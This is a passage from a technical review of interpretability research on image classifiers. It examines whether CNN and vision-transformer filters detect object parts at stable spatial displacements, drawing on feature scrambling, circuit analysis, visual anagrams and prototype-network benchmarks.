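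Masking parts of the image also disrupted deeper networks less. Brendel and Bethge masked the hundred 8×8-pixel squares that mattered most to the 17-pixel BagNet, about 13 per cent of the image. After masking, the average probability of the leading class was 0.15 in VGG-16 and 0.37 in ResNet-152. They take this as a further sign that deeper networks use larger spatial relationships.

### Scrambling features instead of images

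Cutting a photograph into squares and rearranging them can test whether a network uses the arrangement of parts, but it changes more than the arrangement. The cuts run through the parts, so a wheel may become four separate arcs, and the borders between squares create sharp edges that no training photograph contained. If accuracy falls, the broken parts or the new edges could be the cause.

Farahat, Effenberger and Vinck (2022), in *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks*, rearranged the features inside a network instead. They trained a ResNet whose top-layer filters had receptive fields of 11, 23, 47, 95 or 227 pixels. (They call these "effective" fields, but the figures are theoretical limits.) They then froze this base network, removed its final averaging and classification layers, and trained a second network on its feature maps. They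 scrambled the features by moving the whole list of filter values at each position to another position before it reached the second network. The base network had computed every list from an intact image, so the scrambling broke no parts and added no edges.

Every training image was scrambled with the same permutation. This loses no information, but it makes stable displacements between parts almost useless to a convolutional layer, because its filters apply the same weights at every position. For example, if a bicycle's saddle always lies three cells above its wheel, the offset between them after scrambling depends on where the bicycle was in the picture.

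They trained a second network on intact features and randomly permuted the features only at test time. The results differed greatly among line drawings (the Sketchy dataset), ImageNet and a collection of animal photographs.

| | Sketchy | ImageNet | Animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 75,471 drawings | 1.2 million photographs | 37,322 photographs |
| Classes | 125 | 1,000 | 50 |
| Gain from the second network, features intact | Large for small receptive fields | Small | Small |
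| Gain when trained on scrambled features | Smaller, and only for 11 and 23 pixels | None | None |
| Loss from scrambling at test time | Very large | Intermediate | Small |

Two controls support the conclusion that arrangement caused these differences. A second network with only 1×1 filters, which adds depth but can't combine positions, gave only a slight gain. Scrambling features among neighbouring positions did much less harm than scrambling them across the whole image.

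A network trained on scrambled features can adapt to them, so its result shows how much accuracy is possible without arrangement. Scrambling features only at test time shows how much a network trained on intact features relies on their arrangement, although part of the lost accuracy may come from the unfamiliar input. On ImageNet, the second network added little accuracy overall, but scrambling its input noticeably reduced accuracy, so a network can rely on arrangement even when it could have done almost as well without it.

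The ImageNet average also hides large differences between classes. Farahat and colleagues compared each class's F1 score, which reflects both misses and false alarms, before and after scrambling at test time. They included only classes that the network recognised reliably beforehand. With 11-pixel receptive fields, ImageNet classes kept 5 to 91 per cent of their score, and classes in the animal collection kept 61 to 96 per cent. Rapeseed fields, brain coral and zebras, which all have a distinctive surface, were among the least affected, while water towers, electric locomotives and horse carts were among the most affected.

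The worst-affected classes were affected only when the base network had small receptive fields. Once the fields were large enough to contain an informative combination of details, the position of that combination mattered much less. Even for the drawings, enlarging the fields beyond 47 pixels helped little, and a 47-pixel square covers only 4 to 5 per cent of the image.

Farahat and colleagues repeatedly cropped correctly classified images to three quarters of their width and height, until the network recognised none of the crops. Networks with large receptive fields could recognise smaller fragments than networks with small ones. The network with the largest fields recognised a zebra from its face or a patch of stripes. A large field lets a filter respond to a specific combination of features, such as a face, and one such combination can be enough to identify the object. A network limited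 to tiny details needs many of them from across the image. Farahat and colleagues conclude that CNNs use the arrangement of parts to build features of intermediate size, and they found no evidence that CNNs capture the shape of whole objects.

This supports the company and stability claims at short range, because a second network could benefit from intact positions only if features recurred together in fairly regular arrangements. But the experiment treats all the filters together, so it doesn't show that any particular filter responds to a named part or to the part beside it.

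### A car detector read from its weights

In a convolutional network, the weights between two layers specify positions as well as filters, so researchers can sometimes read the arrangement of parts directly from them. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) did this for a filter that detects cars in the mixed4c layer of InceptionV1. Its weights favour windows in the upper part of the area it covers and wheels in the lower part.

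A simplified version in one dimension, with rows counted downwards, shows how this works:

$$y(u)=\max\big(0,\ \mathrm{window}(u-1)+\mathrm{wheel}(u+1)-1\big)$$

If the window filter has a peak of height 1 in row 5 and the wheel filter has one in row 7, the output in row 6 is 1. If the wheel peak is in row 5 and the window peak is in row 7, the two never contribute to the same output cell, so the output is zero everywhere. If the whole car moves down by three rows, so does the response. The strength of the response therefore depends on the displacement between the peaks, not on their absolute positions. A real filter has weights for many other inputs, spread over several cells, so it tolerates some variation in the displacement.

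Olah and colleagues describe a more elaborate example for dogs. Over three layers, one set of filters handles heads that face left and another handles heads that face right, and each set suppresses the other. Filters for a head with a neck respond only when the head is on the correct side. Later filters combine the two sets and respond to heads facing either way. The network could have worked with a jumble of eyes, fur and snouts in any order, and Olah and colleagues were somewhat surprised that training produced something more orderly. They add that some connections bypass the left and right pathways.

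Reading a circuit by hand can show that an ordinary classifier contains at least one filter that uses the relative positions of two neighbouring parts. That is enough to refute the claim that such networks can't represent spatial relations between parts. It can't show how common such filters are, or how much the final classification of a car depends on this one. Olah and colleagues chose examples they considered illustrative, and they describe as anecdotal their evidence that similar features and circuits form in different networks.

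This interpretation could also be wrong, since a filter has many smaller weights that nobody has interpreted. One test would be to swap the filter's upper and lower weights. If the interpretation is right, the filter should then respond to upside-down cars and lose most of its response to upright ones. Olah and colleagues stress that their accounts of circuits allow predictions of this kind, but they don't report this test for the car detector.

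For cars in InceptionV1, the circuit is direct evidence for both the company claim and the stability claim. Training would probably not have produced these weights unless window filters and wheel filters often responded to the same car, with the windows above the wheels. Because a window is not part of a wheel, the circuit also fits the 2018 wording of the neighbour assumption better than most of the evidence does.

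In the next layer, the network no longer has a separate car filter. It spreads the car feature over several filters that seem mainly to detect dogs, an instance of superposition. A method that searched this layer for the companions of a wheel peak could therefore link it to a "dog" filter, perhaps at a very stable displacement. The displacement would be real, but the "dog" label would be misleading because the filter also carries part of the car feature.

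### Rearranging whole objects

The car detector covers part of one object. Psychologists have tested whether networks are sensitive to the arrangement of a whole object's parts, which they call configural shape.

Baker and Elder (2022), in *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape*, used black silhouettes of animals. Their main manipulation, as Samet (2025) describes it in *Investigating Local and Configural Shape Processing with Steady State Visual Evoked Potentials*, was to cut each silhouette in two horizontally, turn one half around and rejoin the halves. This preserves most of the small curves along the outline but changes how the animal's parts fit together. People recognised the altered animals much less well, but the networks' performance did not drop.

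Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) had earlier found similar evidence in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*. They showed VGG-19 silhouettes with scrambled parts, although they used only six images. They concluded that such networks encode short pieces of outline and the relations between them, but not how the pieces fit together as a whole.

Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck (2016) had reached a more favourable conclusion in *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity*. They found that networks trained on ordinary photographs become sensitive to small changes in shape and match human judgements of shape on several sets of test images. According to *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, the networks that Kubilius and colleagues tested classified about 40 per cent of silhouettes correctly. The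 two sets of findings are largely compatible. One property that Kubilius and colleagues tested was whether edges run parallel or converge, which a filter can measure within a small region, without information about the rest of the object.

Another drawback of testing the neighbour assumption with silhouettes is that they have no windows, eyes or fur, so many of the filters that respond to parts of a photograph may not respond at all. If so, those filters produce no peaks, and rearranging the silhouette can't disturb the arrangement of peaks.

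Another popular test uses images in which shape and texture conflict. In 2018, Robert Geirhos and colleagues made images such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People chose the shape about 95 per cent of the time, while an ordinary ResNet-50 chose the texture 70 to 80 per cent of the time. The test measures which cue a network relies on more, rather than how well it can use shape, so a network can raise its shape score by becoming worse at textures, without learning anything about the layout of objects.

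Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, designed a test that avoids this problem. They used an image generator to produce 72 pairs of pictures covering nine kinds of animal. The two pictures in a pair contain the same sixteen square pieces, arranged to form, for example, a wolf in one and an elephant in the other. A network solves a pair only if it classifies both pictures correctly, and its configural shape score is the percentage of pairs it solves.

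Random guessing would solve about one pair, but a network that ignored arrangement completely would solve none, because it would give the same answer for both pictures in a pair. The pictures differ locally only at the borders between pieces, and BagNets help check how much those differences reveal. The table gives the scores of some of the 86 networks.

| Network | Training | Score (%) | Pairs solved |
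|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | Class labels | 5.5 | 4 |
| ResNet-50 | Class labels | 16.7 | 12 |
| Vision transformer, ViT-B/16 | Class labels | 23.6 | 17 |
| Vision transformer, DINOv2-B/14 | Images without labels | 61.1 | 44 |
| Vision transformer, SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Images with text | 77.8 | 56 |
| Vision transformer, EVA-CLIP G/14 | Images with text | 77.8 | 56 |

ResNet-50's twelve pairs are too many for a network that ignores arrangement, though its larger receptive fields may also let it use the borders better than a BagNet can. ResNet-50 still scored far below the best transformers, some of which came close to human performance.

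The transformer architecture alone doesn't explain the gap. ViT-B/16 and SigLIP have about the same accuracy on ImageNet (76 and 75 per cent), and both can relate distant patches, yet SigLIP solves more than three times as many pairs. The kind of training seems to matter more, but the best models also trained on many more images, and these comparisons don't separate the two effects. Training on images with altered textures made networks classify more by shape than by texture but had little or no effect on their anagram scores.

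Doshi and colleagues also compared the internal representations of pictures that share their pieces, their category or neither. In ResNet-50, the representations of two pictures made from the same pieces remained more similar than those of two pictures of the same animal, up to the last layer. In EVA-CLIP, sharing pieces affected similarity more at first, but sharing an animal mattered more after the midpoint, and by the end sharing pieces made no difference.

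Researchers restricted DINOv2's connections in one layer at a time to find where it combines distant patches. When each patch could draw only on patches up to two steps away, the score collapsed, especially for layers in the middle of the network. Allowing only more distant connections barely lowered the score. The same restrictions affected the label-trained ViT-B/16 less, as expected of a network that makes less use of distant relations.

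*When Models See Wholes* (Doshi, Fel and colleagues, 2026) traced how the successful models preserve position. Information about where each patch lies stays geometrically intact into the deeper layers, while long-range connections add context to the information about what each patch contains. CNNs and transformers trained with class labels failed the test even when their ordinary accuracy matched that of the successful models.

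Doshi, Konkle and colleagues note that their test concerns whole objects and doesn't directly measure how a model composes an object from parts. The pieces of an anagram are squares rather than parts such as heads or legs. ResNet-50 could therefore score low and still have many filters for parts, each reliably accompanied by filters for the neighbouring parts.

### Distance, task and category

Much of the apparent disagreement between the experiments comes from differences in the size of the regions they left intact. Scrambling features with 11-pixel receptive fields badly hurts performance on some classes, while fields larger than 47 pixels add little even for drawings. Interactions in VGG-16 become weak beyond about 30 pixels. The pieces of an anagram are 64 pixels wide in a 256-pixel image, so they preserve nearly all the arrangement over these shorter distances. A CNN that relied only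 on this short-range arrangement would fail on the anagrams.

The distances aren't strictly comparable, because the networks and object sizes differ, but they suggest that CNNs trained with class labels mostly use arrangement within regions a few dozen pixels wide. The car detector covers a somewhat wider region. InceptionV1's grid at that depth has 16 pixels between neighbouring cells, so a filter five cells wide can compare peaks up to 64 pixels apart. This fits the finding that deeper networks combine evidence over longer distances than VGG-16.

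This also explains how position can matter less in higher layers while arrangement still matters. Each layer can turn a small arrangement into a single response, as the car detector does with windows and wheels. Pooling the detector's responses removes the car's position but preserves the information that the windows were above the wheels.

How much a network needs the arrangement of parts depends on its task. A detector needs positions to fit a box, and a network classifying drawings has no textures to use. A classifier can usually identify animals in photographs by fur, stripes and faces, so it has perhaps the least reason to use arrangement there. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless found stable arrangements when they tested the explanatory graph on animals, using networks that mostly had to tell one animal category from everything else. Bird anatomy is the simplest explanation for the steady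 displacement between a bird's head and feet.

Weights that favour windows above wheels would be of little use if the two filters seldom responded together or if the displacement between them varied widely, so evidence that a network uses an arrangement supports the company and stability claims. Evidence that it doesn't use one leaves both claims open, because a BagNet can have filters that respond together at stable displacements without using their arrangement.

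The positive evidence is also stronger for some neighbours than for others. Farahat and colleagues' intermediate features favour the 2017 wording, in which the accompanying filters respond to pieces of the same part, such as the eye and muzzle of a zebra's face. The best evidence for the 2018 wording, in which they respond to separate neighbouring parts, is the car detector and the few classes, such as horse carts, whose recognition depends heavily on arrangement.

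A more direct test would start from two filters whose peaks keep a stable displacement, for example on a bird's head and breast. One could shift only the breast filter's map by a few cells and record the change in the class score, then shift both maps together by the same amount as a control. If shifting the breast map alone lowered the score but shifting both did not, the network would depend on the displacement between these two filters. If neither shift lowered the score, the later layers would not be using the displacement, even if it was stable.

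## What a stable neighbour shows about a single filter

Suppose one filter's peaks land on bicycle wheels in most photographs, and another filter's peaks keep a steady displacement from them. That displacement may look like evidence that the first filter detects wheels, whether or not any later layer uses it. This inference is the converse claim, and both the constellation model and the explanatory graph depend on it. The inference is weaker the more often filters that detect no part have equally steady neighbours.

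### Other causes of a steady displacement

Two filters with overlapping receptive fields can respond to the same structure from different cells of the grid. If one filter responds most strongly when a bird's eye lies left of centre in its receptive field, and another when the eye lies right of centre, their peaks will stay a cell or two apart wherever the bird is. One peak may fall on the beak and look like a response to the beak, although the eye caused both peaks.

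A layer may also contain near-duplicate filters, whose peaks coincide or differ by a constant shift. Duplication seems to be common among the best part detectors. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues searched for the best combination of filters for each part, and 57 per cent of the filters they selected were not among the individually best ones. The individually best filters often captured the same aspect of the part.

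Similar crops and poses can hold peaks in place too, even if neither filter follows the animal.

Backgrounds also have regular layouts. In photographs of cars taken from head height, a filter for asphalt and a filter for the skyline could fire at a fairly steady vertical distance from each other, even if neither responds to the car.

### Why correlation matters more than spread

The displacement between two peaks varies less when the peaks move together. If each peak's horizontal position has a standard deviation of 12 pixels, the displacement has a standard deviation of 7.6 pixels when the positions have a correlation of 0.8, and 17 pixels when they are uncorrelated. Because 17 pixels is under 8 per cent of the width of a 224-pixel crop and about the width of one cell in VGG-16's last grid, the displacement can easily look stable even when the positions are uncorrelated.

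Even a spread of 7.6 pixels isn't enough by itself. Two uncorrelated peaks produce the same spread if each varies by only 5.4 pixels, which could happen if every crop puts the animal's head in the same corner. A high correlation shows that when one peak moves, the other moves with it.

Tight crops can hide this evidence. Suppose each peak's position is the sum of a movement shared with the animal and a separate error. If the positions have standard deviations of 12 pixels and a correlation of 0.8, the standard deviation is 10.7 pixels for the shared movement and 5.4 for each error. If tighter crops reduced the shared movement's standard deviation to 2 pixels, the offset's would still be 7.6 pixels, but the correlation would drop to 0.12. It would then be hard to distinguish two filters that follow the bird from two that don't.

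Useful variation comes from animals that stand in different places relative to their surroundings. Shifting the crops at random would not solve the problem, because it would move every peak, including those on grass.

A high correlation rules out cropping as the whole explanation, but leaves the others open:

| Cause of the displacement | Correlation | A test that would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Similar crops and poses | Low | Pair peaks from different photographs |
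| Near-duplicate filters | High | Compare the two feature maps directly |
| One structure driving both filters | High | Hide the supposed neighbouring part |
| Regular background | High | Put the object on a different background |

### A root that can move

A model anchored to the crop, like the top layer of the explanatory graph, can't distinguish a filter whose activation moves with the animal from one that tends to fire in a particular region of the frame. The constellation model's movable root isn't enough to distinguish them either, because it can also stay still.

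The informative quantity is how much the error falls when the root becomes free. Take $M$ filters whose peaks all have the same variance and the same correlation $\rho$ with one another, and place each image's root at the average position that they imply. The remaining squared error, as a share of the error with a fixed root, is

$$(1-\rho)\left(1-\frac{1}{M}\right)$$

For ten uncorrelated filters, the share is 90 per cent. The small improvement arises only because the root is an average of the same peaks. With a correlation of 0.8, the share is 18 per cent. Simon and Rodner start their search with every root at the centre of its image, so they could easily have made this comparison, but they don't report it.

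### Controls in the original studies

Simon and Rodner's comparisons with random channels and Zhang and colleagues' comparisons with raw filters show that selecting filters by their arrangement adds something, but not whether the selected filters detect parts. Three other controls would help show that, but neither study reports any of them.

One is a set of fixed positions in the crop. Simon and Rodner describe something similar in some older methods, which use "blind" parts that always take a patch from the same place in the image. They present their own parts as an improvement, but don't test blind parts with the same classifier. Zhang and colleagues include a baseline that gives a linear classifier the position of each image patch along with its appearance. On the birds its error was 0.3120, the same as without the position. With three labelled heads and thousands of appearance features,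 the classifier was unlikely to rely on two coordinates, so this result doesn't show how well a fixed position would have done.

An untrained network would show how much of the stability comes from the photographs. Filters with random weights still respond to edges and contrast, and a bird against the sky has strong edges in a regular arrangement. Some pairs of random filters could therefore respond at a steady displacement from each other without having learned anything about birds.

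Pairing peaks from different photographs would show how much stability comes from each filter's usual position.

### How much the probability rises

Bayes' rule gives the value of a stable neighbour as evidence. Let $F$ mean that a filter detects a part and $N$ that it has a stable neighbour. Then

$$P(F\mid N)=\frac{P(N\mid F)\,P(F)}{P(N\mid F)\,P(F)+P(N\mid \text{not }F)\,P(\text{not }F)}$$

The table uses 7 per cent for $P(F)$, the average share of AlexNet's fifth-layer filters in which annotators recognised a part of a given class. The other rates are assumptions, since no study has measured them.

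| Part filters with a stable neighbour | Other filters with a stable neighbour | Probability that a filter with a stable neighbour detects a part |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 18% |
| 100% | 30% | 20% |
| 90% | 5% | 58% |
| 90% | 0.75% | 90% |

In the first row, 1,000 filters would include 70 part filters, of which 63 have a stable neighbour, and 930 others, of which 279 have one. Most filters with a stable neighbour would not detect a part. In the second row, every part filter has a stable neighbour, yet the probability hardly changes. It depends most on how rarely the other filters have one, which the missing controls would have measured.

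A 30 per cent rate of stable neighbours among the other filters is plausible. A search of a layer of 512 filters considers 511 candidate neighbours for each filter. If each candidate independently had a 0.07 per cent chance of passing the stability test by accident, about 30 per cent of filters would have at least one that passed. A 5 per cent rate would require a chance of about 0.01 per cent per candidate.

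Several independent neighbours provide more evidence than one. With the rates in the first row, two would raise the probability to 40 per cent and three to 67 per cent. But a near-duplicate of the first neighbour adds nothing, and neighbours that all depend on the same crop or the same bird's outline add little, so the 15 neighbours of a node in the explanatory graph can't count as 15 separate pieces of evidence.

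The result also depends on the starting probability, which is higher for filters that have already passed another test. Among the filters whose removal most reduces a class score, 40 per cent respond to semantic parts. If one of these filters has a stable neighbour, the probability that it responds to a semantic part rises to 67 per cent using the rates in the first row, and to 92 per cent using those in the third.

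### Testing the filter itself

The most direct check is to look at the filter's responses at every strength. The strongest responses show what activates the filter most, but a method that uses ordinary peaks depends on what those peaks usually indicate. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues measured precision, the share of detections that are correct, and recall, the share of part instances found, as they accepted weaker and weaker peaks. The best combinations of filters found as many as 80 per cent of the instances of bicycle wheels, car doors and dogs' heads. For cats' eyes and horses' ears, both the combinations and the single filters found few instances, even when the weakest peaks were accepted.

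Even this test leaves out false alarms on other classes of object. It scored a filter as a detector of cows' heads using only photographs of cows, cropped to the animal, so a response to a lorry would not have counted as an error. One filter in the same layer responds to wheels, legs and paws, depending on the class, so the omission matters to anyone who wants to call a filter a wheel detector without limiting the claim to photographs of cars. The fifteen supposed object detectors in GoogLeNet looked much less selective once other classes were included.

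Setting a filter's map to zero, called ablation, shows whether the network relies on that filter. In AlexNet's fifth layer, 105 filters mattered for at least one of the 16 classes, and few of them mattered for several. Ablation doesn't show what the filter responds to, since a network can rely on a filter that responds to a texture or to nothing people can name.

Hiding part of the image tests what the filter responds to. If the filter detects wheels, covering the wheel should remove most of the filter's response, and covering the saddle should have little effect. Moving only the saddle should not move the peak on the wheel. If covering the saddle weakens the response, the filter depends on more than the wheel. The two peaks may then depend on the same pixels, which makes the steady displacement between them weaker evidence than assumed in the calculation above.

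Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues blacked out individual parts, but they recorded the class score rather than the filters' responses. They note that a blacked-out part keeps its outline, which the network can still use. Filling the part in several different ways, such as with a blurred copy or a uniform colour, would show whether the result depends on the outline.

### How well people predict a filter's response

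Someone who understands what a filter detects should be able to predict how hiding part of an image changes the filter's response. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested this on filters from nine layers of InceptionV1. They took a photograph that strongly activated a filter and made two copies, each with a 90-pixel square covering a different place. One square reduced the filter's average response as much as possible, and the other as little as possible. Participants had to choose the copy that produced the stronger response, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

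Most participants first saw nine reference images for the filter. Depending on the group, these were photographs that activated it strongly, artificial images optimised to activate it, a mixture of the two, or photographs with everything blurred except the most important patch. Online participants answered correctly about 66 to 67 per cent of the time with any of these, compared with 60 per cent without references. Two of the researchers, who knew the task well, did only 1 to 6 percentage points better.

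Simple rules that used no information about the filter did nearly as well. Choosing the copy in which the main object was less hidden was right 63 per cent of the time, as was choosing the copy whose square covered the more uniform area. For most filters, people's accuracy was close to chance or only slightly above it, though a few were much easier.

Part of the difficulty is that neighbouring parts appear together. Zimmermann and colleagues point out that dogs' eyes usually occur in dogs' faces, so it is hard to tell from photographs alone which of the two a filter responds to. A steady displacement between an eye peak and a nose peak has the same weakness, because it only describes photographs that contain both parts. It would be better evidence if it also predicted what happens when one of them is missing.

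The experiment has limits as a test of part detectors. It used each filter's average response over all positions rather than its peak response, and many of the filters came from early layers, where few researchers would expect to find part detectors. It also used only photographs that activated the filter strongly, which should have made the task easier. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) used the same task to compare ways of making reference images, with 191 participants, three networks and 19 classes.

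### Pixels outside the highlighted region

Prototype-part networks provide another test of whether a response depends on the region where it peaks. The best-known example, ProtoPNet, is a CNN with an extra layer of learned patterns called prototypes. It compares each prototype with the list of filter values at every position and uses the best matches to classify the image. To explain a classification, it draws a box around the region where a prototype matched best and shows a similar region from a training image beside it. Someone who sees a box around a beak will assume that the beak produced the match.

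Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, tested this assumption on the bird photographs of CUB200-2011. For each photograph, they took the prototype with the strongest match and changed only pixels outside its box. An algorithm chose the changes in 40 small steps, so as to weaken the match as much as possible. If $g(x)$ is the strength of the match in the original image and $g(\bar x)$ its strength in the altered one, the relative fall is

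$$\frac{g(x)-g(\bar x)}{g(x)}$$

They also measured how far the box moved as one minus the overlap between the old box and the new one. If the match depended only on the pixels in the box, both measures would be zero.

In *ProtoQuant*, Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues (2026) applied the benchmark to a newer model that takes its prototypes from a fixed set of recurring patterns and leaves the underlying network unchanged. The table gives both measures as percentages.

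| Model | Underlying network | Fall in the match | Change of the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | ResNet-34 | 23.7 | 24.0 |
| ProtoPNet | VGG-16 | 7.0 | 17.9 |
| TesNet, a later variant | ResNet-34 | 3.4 | 16.0 |
| ProtoPNet, trained for alignment | ResNet-34 | 1.7 | 8.5 |
| ProtoQuant | ConvNeXt-Tiny | 6.8 | 11.7 |
| ProtoQuant | DeiT-S, a transformer | 0.07 | 20.3 |

VGG-16's smaller receptive field probably explains why ProtoPNet does better with it than with ResNet-34. But the problem can be avoided even with a large receptive field. For the fourth row, Sacha and colleagues ran each training image through the network twice, the second time with everything outside the active region hidden, and penalised any difference between the two responses. They also masked random rectangles in the training images. Accuracy on unaltered photographs stayed at about 76 per cent. Random masking alone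 cut the fall in the match to 5.0 per cent.

One measure isn't enough. In the transformer version of ProtoQuant, match strength hardly changed, but the box lost a fifth of its overlap. Janusz and colleagues attribute this to inaccurate methods for drawing the boxes. The scale may also partly explain the stable strength, because ProtoQuant converts each match into a share of all the prototypes' matches at that position. A share close to one can stay there even when the match itself weakens.

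The changes in this benchmark are deliberately harmful, so they show the effect outside pixels can have rather than their usual effect. A prototype is also a pattern over many channels, whereas a filter produces only one, but the same procedure would work on a single filter. One could draw a box around the filter's peak, change only the pixels outside it, and see whether the peak weakened or moved. If changing a neighbouring part did this, the peak's position would be an unreliable sign of what the filter detects.

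*Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) includes versions of these measures and treats large shifts as a sign that positions on the feature map don't correspond to object parts. *OPAL* reports two other measures, consistency and stability. Consistency is high if a prototype lands on the same labelled part in different images, and stability is high if it still does so after random noise is added. Neither measure tests what causes the match. For example, a prototype that always lands on the beak would score well on consistency even if the shape of the head produced the match.

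Firing on the right part also doesn't show which of the part's properties the filter responds to. *This looks like what?* (2025) suggests changing a single property, such as the colour, and checking whether the prototype still responds. A filter that stops responding to wheels when they are no longer black is a poor wheel detector, even if its neighbours are stable.

### Removing the part and removing everything else

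In *Keeping Parts Honest*, Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026) compared hiding a part with hiding its neighbours in vision transformer classifiers that credit each part of an object with a share of the evidence for a decision. They recomputed a part's evidence after removing all the other parts, and again after removing only the part itself. They tried filling the removed areas with a uniform colour, a blurred copy and noise.

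In a typical model, between 8 and 52 per cent of the evidence attributed to a part changed when the other parts were removed. In the illustrated examples, existing models still assigned a part 75 to 95 per cent of its original evidence after a uniform colour had replaced it, so most of that evidence must have come from elsewhere in the image.

They also ran each highlighted region through the network without the rest of the image. On CUB200-2011, accuracy fell by 33 to 82 percentage points across the five models. Some of this loss could come from the unfamiliar input, so they retrained the last layers on isolated regions. This recovered only part of the lost accuracy.

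*Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability* reports a similar result for DINOv3, a transformer trained without labels. Features taken from a bird's wing predicted the attributes of its head almost as well as features from the head did, and vice versa. Masking the rest of the bird before the network processed the image made features from one part much less informative about the other.

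Tomczyk and colleagues then built a classifier that processes each part separately and combines information from two parts only in a separate term for that pair. The evidence it assigned to each part had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the effect of removing that part, compared with at most 0.34 for the other methods. The neighbour assumption also requires keeping the part and the pair separate, because a steady relation between wheel and saddle is a fact about the pair.

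A CNN filter should usually depend less on distant parts than these transformers do. But the match in a ResNet-34 fell by nearly a quarter when only outside pixels changed, so a CNN's peak may depend on more than the part beneath it.
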